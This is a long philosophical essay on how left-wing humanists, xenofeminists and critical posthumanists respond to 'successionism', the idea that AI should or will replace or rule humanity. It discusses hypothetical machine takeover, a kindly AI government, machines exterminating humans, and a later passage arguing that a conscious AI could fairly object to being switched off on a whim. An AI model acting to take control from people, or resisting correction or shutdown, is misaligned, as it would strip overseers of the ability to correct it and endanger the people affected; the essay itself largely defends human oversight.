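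One of his demands is riskier. In the shortened version he tells us to liberate whatever liberates itself from us, since anything else would perpetuate slavery, and he calls creating such a being an ethical injunction. A duty to free an agent that exists is much easier to defend than a duty to create one. People who doubted that they could live safely alongside a free machine could avoid both enslaving it and submitting to it by not building it yet. Freedom also doesn't include a right to rule. Former slaves were entitled to liberty and an equal vote, and a machine on the same footing would be entitled to no more.

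The xenofeminists would have to add even more, arguing either that human needs no longer count or that machines' needs are so much greater that humans should give way. The first claim contradicts the opening of their manifesto. The second treats one group's needs as a reason to get rid of another group, which conflicts with the collective's aim of building a universal politics from the bottom up rather than imposing it from above. They do speak of social change for "all of our alien kin", which could be stretched to include machines, but kin are additional members of a community, not replacements for the existing ones. The manifesto's demand for large-scale collective planning also rules out case C, where competition decides everything and nobody has agreed to the result.

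Case B is harder for them. They could welcome gradual merger with machines if everyone had access to it and those who refused could live well. But they hold nothing sacred, so they cannot object merely because the last unaltered body is about to disappear. They would have to ask who was pressured to change and who profited.

### Case D: a just society of machines

In case D humanity is gone, and conscious machines flourish and live as equals. Has humanity survived in Negarestani's sense?

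To be more than sentient by Negarestani's standard, the machines would have to argue about how to live, recognise mistakes and change their rules when someone gave them a good reason. Consciousness and equality aren't enough, since designers could make the machines happy and equal by giving them a fixed set of rules that none of them can question.

Negarestani says that the title of the human can pass to anything that meets the criteria of rational agency, "whether an animal or a machine". If humanity is simply the community of beings who give and ask for reasons, then machines that met these criteria would keep humanity in existence even after every member of the species *Homo sapiens* had died.

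But Negarestani's definition covers only what kind of being counts as human, not when one community continues another. If humans died out and reasoning creatures evolved independently in another galaxy, those creatures would count as human by this definition, yet it would be odd to say that we had survived because of them.

The missing element may be what Negarestani calls a "revision trace". He wants claims to carry this record of how they met objections and changed, which distinguishes learning from mere growth. Machines that had grown up among people might have such a record. They might inherit human arguments about justice, find some of them mistaken, and be able to explain why. Part of his *Intelligence and Spirit* (Sequence Press) is called "As If Raising a Child", and an upbringing is a good model for this kind of inheritance. If a plague then killed everyone, the machines would have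 a serious claim to be continuing a human project, stronger than that of a stranger who found our libraries and copied our constitutions.

*Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, a reply to Negarestani's 2025 essay, comes close to a more generous answer. It argues that human memory has always depended on technical supports and could continue in devices without us. That may be true of memory as stored information, but on Negarestani's view somebody has to take responsibility for a commitment, and stored information cannot do that.

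Case D does not specify how humanity ended. If the machines wiped people out, the killing revised nothing, because killing someone does not answer their argument. The machines might still deserve to be called human. Human conquerors who exterminate their neighbours remain human, which is why we can hold them responsible. By the same standard, the machines would be human and guilty. If they later built a just society, they would have to admit that they owed it to a crime they could never put right.

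Even an innocent succession involves a loss that the definition leaves out. A university can survive the departure of everyone who once taught there, and we can be glad that it does, but its survival is no consolation for the deaths of its professors. Someone who says that humanity lives on in the machines means that an activity continues, but the people who used to take part in it also had lives of their own, which have ended.

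A xenofeminist would judge case D differently because she starts from needs. "Everyone's needs are met" would be true of the humans in case D only because there are none. If the machines had abolished every hierarchy that Laboria Cuboniks oppose, she could admire them for it and even call them kin. But she set out to build a politics from the needs of every human, and she cannot complete that work in a world without humans.

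## Critical posthumanism: removing humans from the centre without removing humans

Helen Hester borrowed the word "kin" from Donna Haraway, a biologist by training whose essays helped start critical posthumanism. Like many successionists, critical posthumanists deny that humans rank above everything else. They don't share the successionist conclusion that machines should take over, though some of their arguments give weaker grounds than others for rejecting it.

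### After humanism, not after humans

Herbrechter blames part of the confusion on the word "posthumanism", which can mean either talk about a being called the posthuman or a way of thinking that comes after humanism. He treats the posthuman as a figure, like the cyborg or the zombie, that people use to express their hopes and fears. Posthumanism is a discourse, and its critical version keeps asking what it means to be human. He uses "transhumanism" for the expectation that the figure will arrive and supplant us.

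He objects that humanism defines humans as radically different from everything else. He credits it with real cultural, moral and scientific achievements, and says critical posthumanists cannot afford to be radically antihumanist, "and certainly not antihuman". He wants AI to assist people, not replace them. If machines do come to threaten us, he expects the cause to be particular people and corporations who want machines to have a life of their own, rather than any desire of the technology's own.

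Herbrechter also admits a weakness in his own side's position. Many posthumanists say that tools made us human in the first place. A transhumanist can then ask why a species that has always been technological should resist becoming entirely so. Herbrechter answers that each technology should be judged separately, by how it changes people's relation to the world and what harm it does in the process.

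In *Human Retrospective*, Herbrechter writes a mock encyclopaedia entry about humanity after its extinction. In the entry, transhumanists accept an inorganic "successor species", while critical posthumanists oppose human self-replacement and want as many species as possible to survive. The transhumanists also believe that humans alone are responsible for the survival of intelligent life, perhaps in the whole universe, and the entry lists such hubris among the causes of the extinction. One can make the same charge against successionists who say that humanity's task is to pass on the flame of consciousness, since they give humans the most important job in the cosmos while claiming that humans are nothing special.

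### Haraway's cyborgs and her kin

In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985, reprinted in 2016), Haraway defines a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism, and says that people in the late twentieth century already are cyborgs. She thinks three boundaries have broken down:

- Human and animal: neither language, tool use nor social behaviour convincingly separates them any more.
- Organism and machine: machines used not to move or design themselves, but now "we are not so sure".
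- Physical and non-physical: microelectronic devices are everywhere, and almost nobody can see them.

She celebrates this with reservations. A cyborg world might impose a final "grid of control" on the planet, or it might free people from fear of their kinship with animals and machines, and she wants readers to keep both possibilities in view. Cyborgs are the offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and she hopes they will be unfaithful to their parents. Viewpoint Magazine's *Cthulhu plays no role for me* (2017) stresses that the cyborg is a worker rather than an android, such as a woman making cheap computer chips on the night shift.

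Towards the end of the *Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway lists pairs such as mind and body, culture and nature, maker and made. She argues that these pairs have helped people dominate women, people of colour, workers and animals. She writes that a machine is part of us, not something "to be animated, worshipped, and dominated", and that we can be responsible for it.

Haraway wasn't writing about machine successors, but her objection to worshipping or dominating machines applies to both sides of the present argument. A successionist who wants people to bow to a superior intelligence worships the machine, and a company that exploited a conscious machine would dominate it. Haraway adds that machines "do not dominate or threaten us". That was easier to believe in 1985. A wheelchair is part of its user's life in a way that a system with its own plans is not. Such a system looks more like the self "untied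 at last from all dependency", which her essay describes as the terrible end point of Western domination.

Haraway later moved from cyborgs to other species. In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Plantationocene, Chthulucene* (2015), she calls herself "a compost-ist, not a posthuman-ist" and proposes the slogan "Make Kin Not Babies!" Kin are beings whom people care for, whatever their ancestry or species. She wants many species to flourish together in communities "that include people". But she also hopes that the human population might fall to two or three billion in a couple of hundred years, from the 11 billion she expected near the end of this century.

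Viewpoint Magazine's reviewer, who had come to Marx through the cyborg, was appalled by the new vision, calling it "not so much post- as anti-human" and asking how eight billion people could disappear without coercion or genocide. The fall in births required is less alarming than this suggests. If the population peaked at 11 billion in 2100 and fell to three billion by 2215, each generation would have to be about 30 per cent smaller than the last. That means roughly one and a half children per woman, and several European and East Asian countries already have fewer without coercion.

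The reviewer's political objection is stronger. Not every country would choose small families, and a government that adopted two billion as a target might enforce it, as governments have done before. Haraway knows this history and asks for change especially in rich, high-consumption regions. She also needs a reason to stop at two billion if fewer humans would be better for everything else. Her reason has to be that people are among the creatures who should flourish. That premise separates her from anyone who would welcome human extinction, and it does not follow from her concern for other species.

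### Braidotti on who counted as human

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti combines two criticisms that have separate histories. In *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), she first attacks "Man", the rational individual whom European humanists presented as the measure of all things, and whom she represents with Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a well-proportioned man in a circle. Universal rights did not cover people who did not resemble him. Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791 and was later guillotined. Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in what became Haiti, tried to apply the principle of equality to slaves, and France responded with force. Braidotti concludes that "human" has never been a neutral term and that it marks who has access to "entitlement and privileges".

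She also criticises the ranking of species, but the historical examples give less support to this part of her argument. De Gouges and Louverture demanded what the revolutionaries had promised to everyone, so a Marxist humanist can say that the promise was good and the revolutionaries broke it. Extending the criticism of "Man" to the treatment of animals requires a further argument, which Herbrechter provides. He argues that as long as people may do what they like to animals, they can do the same to other people by first describing them as animals. This is a good reason to distrust a class of beings who don't count, although it doesn't prove that all species matter equally.

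Braidotti extends her equality to technology. She holds that thinking goes on in all living matter and in self-organising technical networks, and she uses the Latin word *potentia* for a being's power to affect others and be affected by them. This makes equality very broad, since even a thermostat affects things and responds to them. But she also says that beings have this power to different degrees, which creates a risk that others will use it to rank them. Dan Faggella uses the same word for the quality that would make an AI a worthy successor, and he ranks beings by how much of it they have. Braidotti refuses to rank them because of her feminist and anti-racist politics, so someone who adopted her theory of matter without her politics could end up agreeing with Faggella.

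Braidotti is more useful on case C, where firms replace people because competition rewards it. She says that today's capitalism already blurs the line between humans and other species, because it profits from seeds, cells, animals and people alike. She calls this a spurious way of uniting them. Her example is a Spanish greenhouse that looks like a moon station but depends on unregistered migrants to pick the crop. The firms in case C would treat humans and machines alike, as costs. A critical posthumanist can oppose that without claiming that humans are a higher kind of being, since nobody in such an economy has any standing.

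### Hayles on living with machines

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic who first trained as a chemist, wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly in reply to Hans Moravec's idea of copying minds into computers. She argued that a mind is not a pattern that can leave its body without being changed. She also thought that one conception of the human, the self-sufficient individual, was ending, and that it had only ever suited people with money and leisure. Herbrechter explains that the title is in the past tense because the wish to escape the body was already present when researchers founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

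Hayles's recent book, *Bacteria to AI*, is about the different ways creatures and machines think. In a short account of it, *N. Katherine Hayles's "Bacteria to AI"* (2025), she separates cognition from consciousness. Most living things are not conscious, she says, but all of them, even bacteria, have some cognitive abilities. Each species builds its own world out of what it can sense and do. Humans, other organisms and computers also form "cognitive assemblages", in which they exchange information and meanings, so algorithms are already involved at several levels in many human decisions. She calls the resulting bond between humans and intelligent machines "technosymbiosis".

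Hayles does not expect this bond to keep people safe. The environmentalist James Lovelock imagined that intelligent machines would write their own code, escape human command and still want our help to keep the Earth cool. Hayles calls this "wistful" and thinks it far more likely that such machines would try to exterminate us as soon as possible, given what people have done to the climate.

This is hard to reconcile with her claim that humans and machines depend on each other, unless the dependence is temporary. Today's machines would stop without people to mine copper, build chips and mend power lines, so machines would have to keep people alive to keep running. Once robots could do all that work, machines would no longer need people. People can also be entangled with something that harms them. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she points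 out that for biologists symbiosis includes parasitism, where one species benefits at the other's expense.

She also insists in that interview that organisms act as individuals. Gut bacteria may influence someone's decisions, but the person still decides, and she thinks evolution makes no sense without individuals who strive to go on living. If people were only temporary parts of a network, it would be hard to say who loses anything when the network replaces them with machines. Because Hayles treats people as individuals, she can answer that each person does.

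### Caurine's communism of many species

In *Communist Reconstruction and the Limits of the Human Species*, an essay for *Heatwave*, J. Caurine brings the criticism of human-centredness into communist theory, arguing that "humanity" is an abstraction produced by capitalism. Biologists use *Homo sapiens* to name a species, but capitalism turns it into a social category, because people now live by selling a capacity to work that all humans are supposed to share. Whoever can do such labour counts as human in this sense, and everything else in production counts as an undifferentiated nonhuman mass.

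Caurine complains that communists have taken over this abstraction and made it the hero of history. Amadeo Bordiga, an Italian communist leader of the early twentieth century, called communism "a life plan for the species", but he at least meant a real biological species. His follower Jacques Camatte argued that capital had destroyed all the older local communities and bound people together through the market, and that revolution would turn this into a true human community. Caurine thinks Camatte lost the biological basis of Bordiga's idea, leaving his "human community" as capitalism's abstraction "dressed in revolutionary costume".

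In place of the species, Caurine puts the planet's cycles of water, carbon, soil and living things, which people depend on. A communist society would have to plan with all of these in mind. It would do so through an "ecological council", an enlarged version of the councils of recallable delegates that workers formed in early twentieth-century revolutions. Members would use ecological science to take account of what other species need; Caurine dismisses attempts to commune with plants. The essay doesn't explain how a forest would be represented, or who would decide when its needs conflicted with a village's.

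Caurine's proposed minimum test of success is non-domination, which the communist writers Phil Neel and Nick Chavez call the guiding principle of a communist society. Caurine concedes that it is "not entirely clear" what domination between species is, and that it must differ from harm. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit offer a helpful definition, on which one party dominates another when it can interfere with the other's life as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. By this definition, a wolf that eats a sheep harms it without dominating it, while a farmer who owns the sheep dominates it even when he treats it kindly.

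The historical claim is the weakest part. People drew a sharp line between themselves and animals long before anyone worked for wages, and they may not stop when wages disappear. Caurine partly admits this, expecting that most people in a communist society might still favour their own species for practical reasons.

The essay is about living nature and does not discuss AI, but one footnote suggests that its argument could cover machines as well. Caurine writes that capitalism assigns tools and machinery to the nonhuman mass because they cannot produce surplus value. If that is the only reason for the line between humans and machines, a communist society that had abolished wage labour would have no more reason to exclude machines than to exclude rivers.

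But a river can matter to a plan even though it can't be dominated. The council has to know how much water there is, but the river has no interests to override. On Caurine's argument, planners would therefore have to account for every machine, mostly as a user of electricity, metals and land, but a machine would have a claim against being dominated only if it had interests or a will that others could override. Extended this way, the argument implies that a conscious AI could object to being owned, and that people and sheep could object just as strongly to being ruled by it.

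### Equal standing and reversed rank

Someone who denies that humans rank above machines may think that neither ranks above the other, or that machines rank higher. Similarly, if only landowners can vote in a town, reformers might give everybody a vote, or they might take it from the landowners and give it to the tenants alone. Both reforms end the landowners' privilege, but the second gives that privilege to the tenants. Successionists often think that machines rank higher. Faggella looks for a successor worth more than we are, and Richard Sutton asks why a cleverer AI should not be more powerful.

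Their complaint that humans are speciesist then applies to them too, since they still rank beings, by intelligence or *potentia*. In *Re-thinking "Human-centric" AI* (2021), Nandita Biswas Mellamphy draws on the philosopher Val Plumwood, who objects that such rankings treat the party on top as an end in itself and the party below as merely useful. Biswas Mellamphy separates critical posthumanism, which keeps some human oversight of machines, from a "speculative" kind that would remove humans from command and give priority to nonhuman reasons. She thinks the speculative kind may be needed to get rid of human-centredness altogether. It would do that, but it would keep the position of command and give it to nonhumans.

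The standard by which machines are said to surpass humans also seems to be a human one. Cybernetic Forests' *Searching for Posthumanist AI* is sceptical of AI "believers" who call it arrogant to put human culture above machine intelligence, since the machines speak our languages and tell stories like ours. The writer would rather listen to birds, fish or mushrooms. A successionist who ranks beings by their skill at mathematics and conversation is still using the talents humanists value most, even if machines now rank first. Some posthumanists have been less wary, and *Humanism strikes back?* questions their enthusiasm for generative AI, which they welcomed because it seemed to unsettle humanist ideas.

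A more careful successionist might accept equal standing and still favour replacement, because machines could have more happiness in total. Critical posthumanists can resist this argument only if equal standing means not just equal weight in that total but also that nobody may get rid of one group to benefit another. This is the premise they most need, and Haraway and Braidotti clearly believe it, but they rarely argue for it.

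### Objecting to extinction without appealing to species

A person who gives species no moral weight cannot object to human extinction on the ground that the species is ours. If machines killed everyone, she could still object without that ground, because each victim would lose their life.

Gentle extinction, in which people live out their lives but have no children, is a more difficult case. One answer appeals to relations. People are friends, teachers, neighbours and keepers of animals, and they care what happens to those they leave behind. The last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it or carry on what it had started. This is a serious loss, and describing it doesn't require believing that humans are superior. But machines could nurse the old and continue their work, and some people might be content with that.

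Another answer is that others depend on us. The abstract of *Bacteria to AI* (2025) describes humans as driving the planet towards catastrophe, but also as the only species able to act against it on a global scale. Dogs and dairy cows would fare badly without people, but most wild animals might do better. Somebody has to watch over nuclear waste, though capable machines could do that. Dependence gives people duties while they are here, but it is a poor reason for them to exist forever.

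Non-domination is the strongest objection to any extinction that someone imposes. It gives grounds to condemn killing, forced sterilisation and an economy that leaves people too poor to have children, but not an extinction that everybody freely chose. I think a critical posthumanist should accept this result. She could mourn the end of humanity, as she would mourn the end of tigers, and try to persuade people to have children, but she could not say that those who declined had wronged anyone.

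She has one objection that most humanists lack, which is that experiential succession would also leave no whales, crows or dogs. Herbrechter would "possibly" extend solidarity to technological forms of life, but only if nobody places them above the preservation of biodiversity. A world that had lost every animal would fail that condition, no matter how happy its machines were.

### Case A: a member, not a ruler

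Marxist humanists object to the kindly machine government of case A because under it humans no longer direct their common life. Critical posthumanists never thought humans should direct everything alone, so they might seem ready to accept such a government.

Critical posthumanists have reason to reject Case A. Biswas Mellamphy quotes Aristotle's claim that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them safe. Aristotle used the same pattern of argument to defend the rule of men over women and of masters over slaves. Case A repeats it with machines as the rulers and people as the tame animals. Someone who rejects the argument when it favours humans cannot consistently accept it when it favours machines, even if the machines do keep people safe. The machines also dominate people by Pettit's definition, however kindly they behave.

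Equal standing suggests instead that machines would belong to shared institutions without ruling them. Caurine's councils are a rough model, though applying them to AI is an inference. A council that manages a river, for example, might include delegates from farmers, fishers and townspeople, an ecologist who reports on the fish, and an AI system that forecasts floods and proposes how to share the water. The others could question the proposal, reject it and replace the system. If the machine turned out to have interests of its own, it could also speak for itself and vote.

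Such a council could slide back into case A without anyone noticing. If the machine's forecasts were always better and no one else could check them, the other members would soon approve whatever it proposed. The council would therefore need the transparent planning that Caurine demands, including people or independent machines who could find an error and explain it to the rest. It would also need to know who owned the system, because a machine owned by a water company would give that company a second delegate.

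Human oversight seems to place people above the machine, because they can switch it off and it can't switch them off. As long as there is no good evidence that the machine has interests, this wrongs nobody. Even if it had interests, equal members of a society need not face identical limits. Democracies keep soldiers under civilian command because soldiers have weapons, without implying that their lives are worth less than other people's. A machine that could overpower everyone else on the council would need tighter limits for the same reason. It could still fairly demand that people justify the limits, review them, and not switch it off on a whim.

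The law has barely begun to deal with this. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the European Union's AI Act cannot reach its own goals because it relies on an outdated division between human and machine. That may be right, but rules that put humans first also restrain the companies that build the machines. If legislators removed those rules before creating shared institutions to replace them, the companies would benefit far more than the machines would.

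## Whether left antihumanism feeds successionism, and who now sides with whom

Paul Mason, who wants humans to have the right to control machines, thinks theory on the academic left has made its readers less inclined to oppose machine rule, even while giving them good reasons to oppose it. In *Clear Bright Future* he writes that humanism faces its biggest attack since Shakespeare and Galileo. The threats he lists include AI, information theory, free-market economics and governments hostile to human rights. According to the International Marxist-Humanist, he also accuses left-wing theorists of helping to make this attack possible.

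### Two versions of the charge

Mason starts from Althusser's idea that history is a process without a subject, and argues that if nobody makes history, people have almost no way to resist it. Althusser still wanted a revolution, so he needed an "escape hatch", a Leninist party in which a few intellectuals and advanced workers would rouse the passive masses. In Mason's account, Foucault then borrowed the process without a subject but dropped capital, the laws of motion and finally the idea that anyone can know the world. Donna Haraway told readers they were already cyborgs. Someone who accepted all of this would have few grounds for objecting to a company that announced the end of free will. Mason asks his readers to decide consciously that they are not yet posthuman.

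Althusser taught Foucault, and both men shaped how universities teach the humanities, but this is influence among left-wing theorists. Left antihumanism feeds successionism only if it also influenced people who build the machines, or dissuaded people who would otherwise have opposed them. The left did weaken in the decades when these theories were popular, but in the same decades factories closed, unions lost members and the Soviet Union collapsed, so the theories may not explain the decline.

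Tumino (2024), in *Animal Matters and Sublime Pets*, offers a more economic version of the argument. He argues that welfare states used humanist language to justify sharing resources for the good of all. In his account, poststructuralists such as Jacques Derrida, who treated "Man" as a product of language, attacked this universalism as oppressive and so helped governments justify selling off public property. Poststructuralism had lost its appeal after the financial crash of 2007–08, and posthumanism replaced it. Tumino thinks posthumanism suits the biotech and "green" industries, where investors now expect the largest profits. One of his examples is Haraway's remark that only about a tenth of the cells in her body contain human genomes, while the rest are bacteria, fungi and the like. He complains that posthumanists take such findings from a commercial science and use them to imagine a harmony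 between species in which the conflict between workers and owners has vanished.

Tumino compares the use of poststructuralism to the CIA's use of abstract painting against socialist ideas after the Second World War. Historians can trace the CIA's money to particular exhibitions, whereas Tumino argues mostly that poststructuralism suited the ruling class at a time when it wanted to privatise. But Augusto Pinochet's Chile and Margaret Thatcher's Britain, which privatised early, could already justify doing so with the ideas of Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, so neither government needed poststructuralists such as Derrida.

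He writes about animals, so applying his argument to machine successors is an inference. A theory that blurs the line between people and machines would plausibly suit companies that want to sell machines as colleagues, though it could suit them even if they had never heard of it.

### What would show causation

Anyone who wants to prove that left antihumanism fed successionism would need three kinds of evidence.

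- Successionists, or the people who taught them, read the theory and took a premise from it.
- Where the two groups use the same words, they did not both get them from somewhere else.
- Left-wing groups with antihumanist theories resisted machine replacement less than similar groups with humanist ones.

A good rival explanation for the shared vocabulary is that transhumanism and critical posthumanism may both descend from cybernetics. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, draws on Dan Zimmer's work on cyberneticists, who described slime moulds, families, firms and computers as systems that process information to keep themselves going. Some of their heirs concentrated on the information and came to believe that a mind could leave its body, while others concentrated on the systems and came to believe that nothing survives apart from its surroundings. Dan Faggella and Rosi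 Braidotti also both use the term *potentia*, but each could have found it in the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, whose use of it is famous.

Evidence about resistance is scarce, and some of it counts against Mason. In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, Griziotti (2026) draws on the posthumanist Karen Barad and the philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon, and he fiercely opposes the AI industry. He treats AI as the core of a "technofascist megamachine" that extends from Israeli targeting software to American weapons systems, and wants to replace it with data cooperatives and user-run networks. Mason could fairly object that Griziotti also discards the opposition between AI and the human, which makes it harder to say what would be wrong with machine succession in particular. But this hardly shows that posthumanist theory has made Griziotti passive.

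### What successionists cite

Defenders of the theorists reply that successionists get their ideas from evolution, physics and utilitarian ethics. The quotations in Émile Torres's Truthdig article support them. Hans Moravec wrote in 1989 that our genes, after four billion years of competing, had "finally outsmarted themselves". The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber takes comfort in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards greater complexity. Guillaume Verdon argues that some other form of life will have to settle space because humans are badly adapted to it. Derek Shiller bases his argument on the better lives that artificial creatures could have. None of them appeals to a French theorist. The article is a polemic, not a survey, but Torres had no obvious reason to leave such appeals out.

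Nick Land is the main exception. He taught philosophy at a British university in the 1990s and built his early work on Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Thomas counts him among the developers of neoreaction, a movement that wants to break democracies up into privately owned states run by chief executives or monarchs. Land also connects French philosophy to Silicon Valley. Thomas notes that the investor Marc Andreessen, who identifies with effective accelerationism, names Land as one of the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

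Less left antihumanism reached Andreessen through Land than one might expect. Land is on the right, and he reached Andreessen as a prophet of markets and machines. Andreessen also insists, as quoted in Truthdig, that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He may not mean it, but it would be an odd thing to write if he had learned from Land that humans don't matter. If Silicon Valley reads a left-wing author, it is much more likely to be the novelist Iain M. Banks than Althusser or Foucault. Boucher and McAvan count Sam Altman of OpenAI among Banks's admirers.

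On this evidence, left antihumanism is at most a minor source of successionism. More citations of French theorists would not have refuted the successionists, because where an idea comes from does not determine whether it is true.

### Kirsch's pairing

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the poet and critic Adam Kirsch argues that antihumanists and transhumanists both think humanity's reign is nearly over and that we should be glad. His "Anthropocene antihumanists" are so appalled by what people have done to the planet that they look forward to our disappearance, while transhumanists expect technology to produce something better than us. Kirsch doesn't say that one camp taught the other, and in his essay *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* he says that many of the people he describes want nothing to do with one another.

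Kirsch's most extreme example is the philosopher Patricia MacCormack. The New York Review of Books quotes her call for an end to the human "both conceptually as exceptionalized and actually as a species", and she wants people to bring this about by having no more children. She is the best evidence for anyone who fears where such theory leads, because she goes from denying that humans are exceptional to wanting them gone. But the second position doesn't follow from the first, and she wants the planet to go to other animals, so a world of data centres would presumably horrify her.

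The reviewer objects that Kirsch groups her with philosophers such as Graham Harman and Jane Bennett, who only deny that humans are a separate and higher kind of thing. The reviewer says Buddhism would also be antihuman by that standard. The reviewer also complains that Kirsch neglects capitalism, and thinks Elon Musk's worry that AI will make people obsolete is unwittingly a fear of what capital does with technology.

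Conservatives had noticed the pairing by 1994, when one critic wrote that the robots of one camp and the wild, Sasquatch-like future beings of the other were two sides of the same coin. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, the same critic's review in The New Atlantis, faults Kirsch for finding no reason to refuse either. Kirsch thinks a humanist who sets a limit to progress betrays freedom and reason, and he ends by hoping that we are not unlucky enough to belong to the last generation. He could have found a reason to refuse both in Bernard Williams's remark that human beings need no cosmic justification for siding with one another.

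### Ćirković's reply

In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), the astronomer Milan Ćirković, a defender of transhumanism, argues that the two camps are not alike. He objects to Kirsch's assumption that when something more advanced evolves, whatever came before must die out. Biology suggests otherwise, since bacteria found new places to live after complex cells appeared, and birds and lizards survived the spread of mammals. Most transhumanists, he says, neither want ordinary humans to go extinct nor think it unavoidable. He adds that extinction ends all further choices, whereas a transhumanist future would leave them open.

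The biology shows that an older form can survive the arrival of a newer one, but not that it usually will. The Neanderthals, for example, disappeared after our own species reached Europe. Survival also doesn't guarantee control. Gorillas still exist, but people decide what happens to their forests. If machines treated us the same way, Ćirković could truthfully say that humans had not gone extinct, but we would still have lost control of the future.

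He also weakens his own case. He allows that the transhumanist path might eventually lead to a world with no one of our form in it, and says such a world could still keep our values. He then quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who calls AIs our descendants and says natural selection "does not approve" of favouring our own generation over them. Natural selection doesn't approve of anything, but a reader who accepted Hanson's argument would have less reason to mind being replaced, which is the attitude Kirsch was describing.

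Torres finds a difference that is much less flattering to the technologists. According to Truthdig, most pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, while someone who sees AI as the next step in cosmic evolution can accept a takeover that nobody agreed to. Kirsch's symmetry is therefore partly false, but Ćirković is wrong to think that the differences always favour his own side. The symmetry still holds for transhumanists who want humanity replaced, but not for those who want enhanced and ordinary people to live side by side.

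### Up, down and Team Human

Some writers think these disputes no longer fit the division between left and right. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, published a manifesto for "Up-Wingers" in 1973. He complained that the left-right establishment accepted the human predicament and merely tried to make it more bearable. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later described a rivalry between up-wingers, who are transhumanists and favour taking technological risks, and down-wingers, who are posthumanists and environmentalists and favour precaution.

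Thomas sides with the down-wingers. He points out that both wings have stopped putting humans at the centre, but up-wingers did so by ranking everything by intelligence. Fuller, for example, imagines a "Republic of Humanity" that could admit animals and machines and expel people, depending on whether they can assert themselves against resistance. Thomas's down-wingers don't rank beings this way, because they stress that bodies depend on one another and on their surroundings. But they reject human supremacy, as do technologists whose politics they detest.

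The new up/down axis leaves out too much. Two down-wingers might disagree about who should own a power station, and a socialist might want both rapid research and public control of it. Thomas himself concludes that his side should refuse the up/down framing, because old disputes about justice and equality will not go away. He also admits that critical posthumanists are better at describing the world than at inspiring mass action. Their openness and vagueness are partly deliberate, since they distrust fixed doctrines. This could make them weak opponents of successionism, though it would not make them successionists. Thomas's admission therefore lends some support to a modest version of Mason's charge.

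Torres divides the sides differently. Members of "Team Human", a name Torres takes from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, oppose any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise our species within the next few centuries or millennia. This definition excludes some people who call themselves humanists. Musk wrote that the real battle was "between the extinctionists and the humanists" and counted himself among the latter, but Torres puts him on the other team because he wants to merge brains with AI. The definition also includes people who reject the humanist label. Stefan Herbrechter would qualify because he opposes human self-replacement, and he would not have to claim that humans are superior.

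Writers use "antihumanist" in different senses. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls the AI industry's aim an "antihumanist project" and opens with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating at length before agreeing that the human race should survive. Torres uses the word to describe an attitude to people, and a reader who confused this with Althusser's use might conclude that Althusser and Thiel were allies.

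### The Pope and the socialists

Socialist humanists have a more surprising ally in Pope Leo XIV. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, is about human dignity and AI, and it pleased people who agree on little else. Richards (2026) welcomed it in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, on the conservative site The Daily Signal. The priest James Martin, in reactions collected by the Jesuits (2026), called it the most cogent Catholic critique of capitalism he had read.

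Baker (2026) argues in *Pope Leo's First Encyclical Is a Game Changer*, an essay in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that the Pope's main complaint is about participation. When important decisions pass to systems that a wealthy few design and control, everyone else loses the chance to take part in making history. Leo says God calls people to cooperate in creation, not to be "disinterested observers of technological processes". A Marxist who thinks people have to free themselves would object to the kindly machine government of case A in almost the same terms.

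Their reasons are nearly opposite. Leo holds that God gives human beings their task, while Marx thought that owing one's life to a creator was a form of dependence. The agreement also does not extend to what people may do with their bodies. Leo calls abortion gravely wrong, whereas the xenofeminists want activists to make it easier to get. Baker notes that some other Christian critics of technology, such as Paul Kingsnorth, link Silicon Valley's transhumanism to transgender identity, and that Leo does not. Thiel also links the two, but he wants transformation to go further. He told an interviewer that changing one's sex organs was not enough, and that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Left-wing humanists who join religious conservatives against machine succession will need to explain why they object to replacing people but not to people changing themselves.

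They have a practical reason to try. Baker observes that the Church accompanies its members from birth to death all over the world, and that the secular left has had nothing comparable since the Communist Party.

Two questions sort these allies and opponents better than the words "humanist" and "antihumanist" do.

| | Humans have a special standing | Humans have no special standing |
|---|---|---|
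| Opposes machine succession | Socialist humanists, Pope Leo | Critical posthumanists |
| Accepts some form of it | People who would let a friendly AI govern for humans' benefit | Successionists such as Faggella and Richard Sutton |

The bottom left cell is a problem for Mason because it shows that a firm belief in human worth does not protect anyone against control succession.

### Who on the left talks about it

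Few left-wing writers seem to have addressed successionism by name, even in 2026. Torres has, mainly to complain that the term hides other kinds of enthusiasm for human extinction. Sigal Samuel, in an essay for Vox, calls for a new humanism before the successionists win, but Vox is a mainstream liberal outlet.

More writers on the left approach the subject through related topics. In *Tech Billionaires, the AI Threat, and Resistance*, Hart-Landsberg (2026) examines the transhumanism of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) asks whether big technology companies and the "spectre" of superintelligence belong to a new, fascist pattern of capitalist power. Both writers give reasons to fear the people who own the machines, but someone could share these fears and still think that no machine will ever govern.

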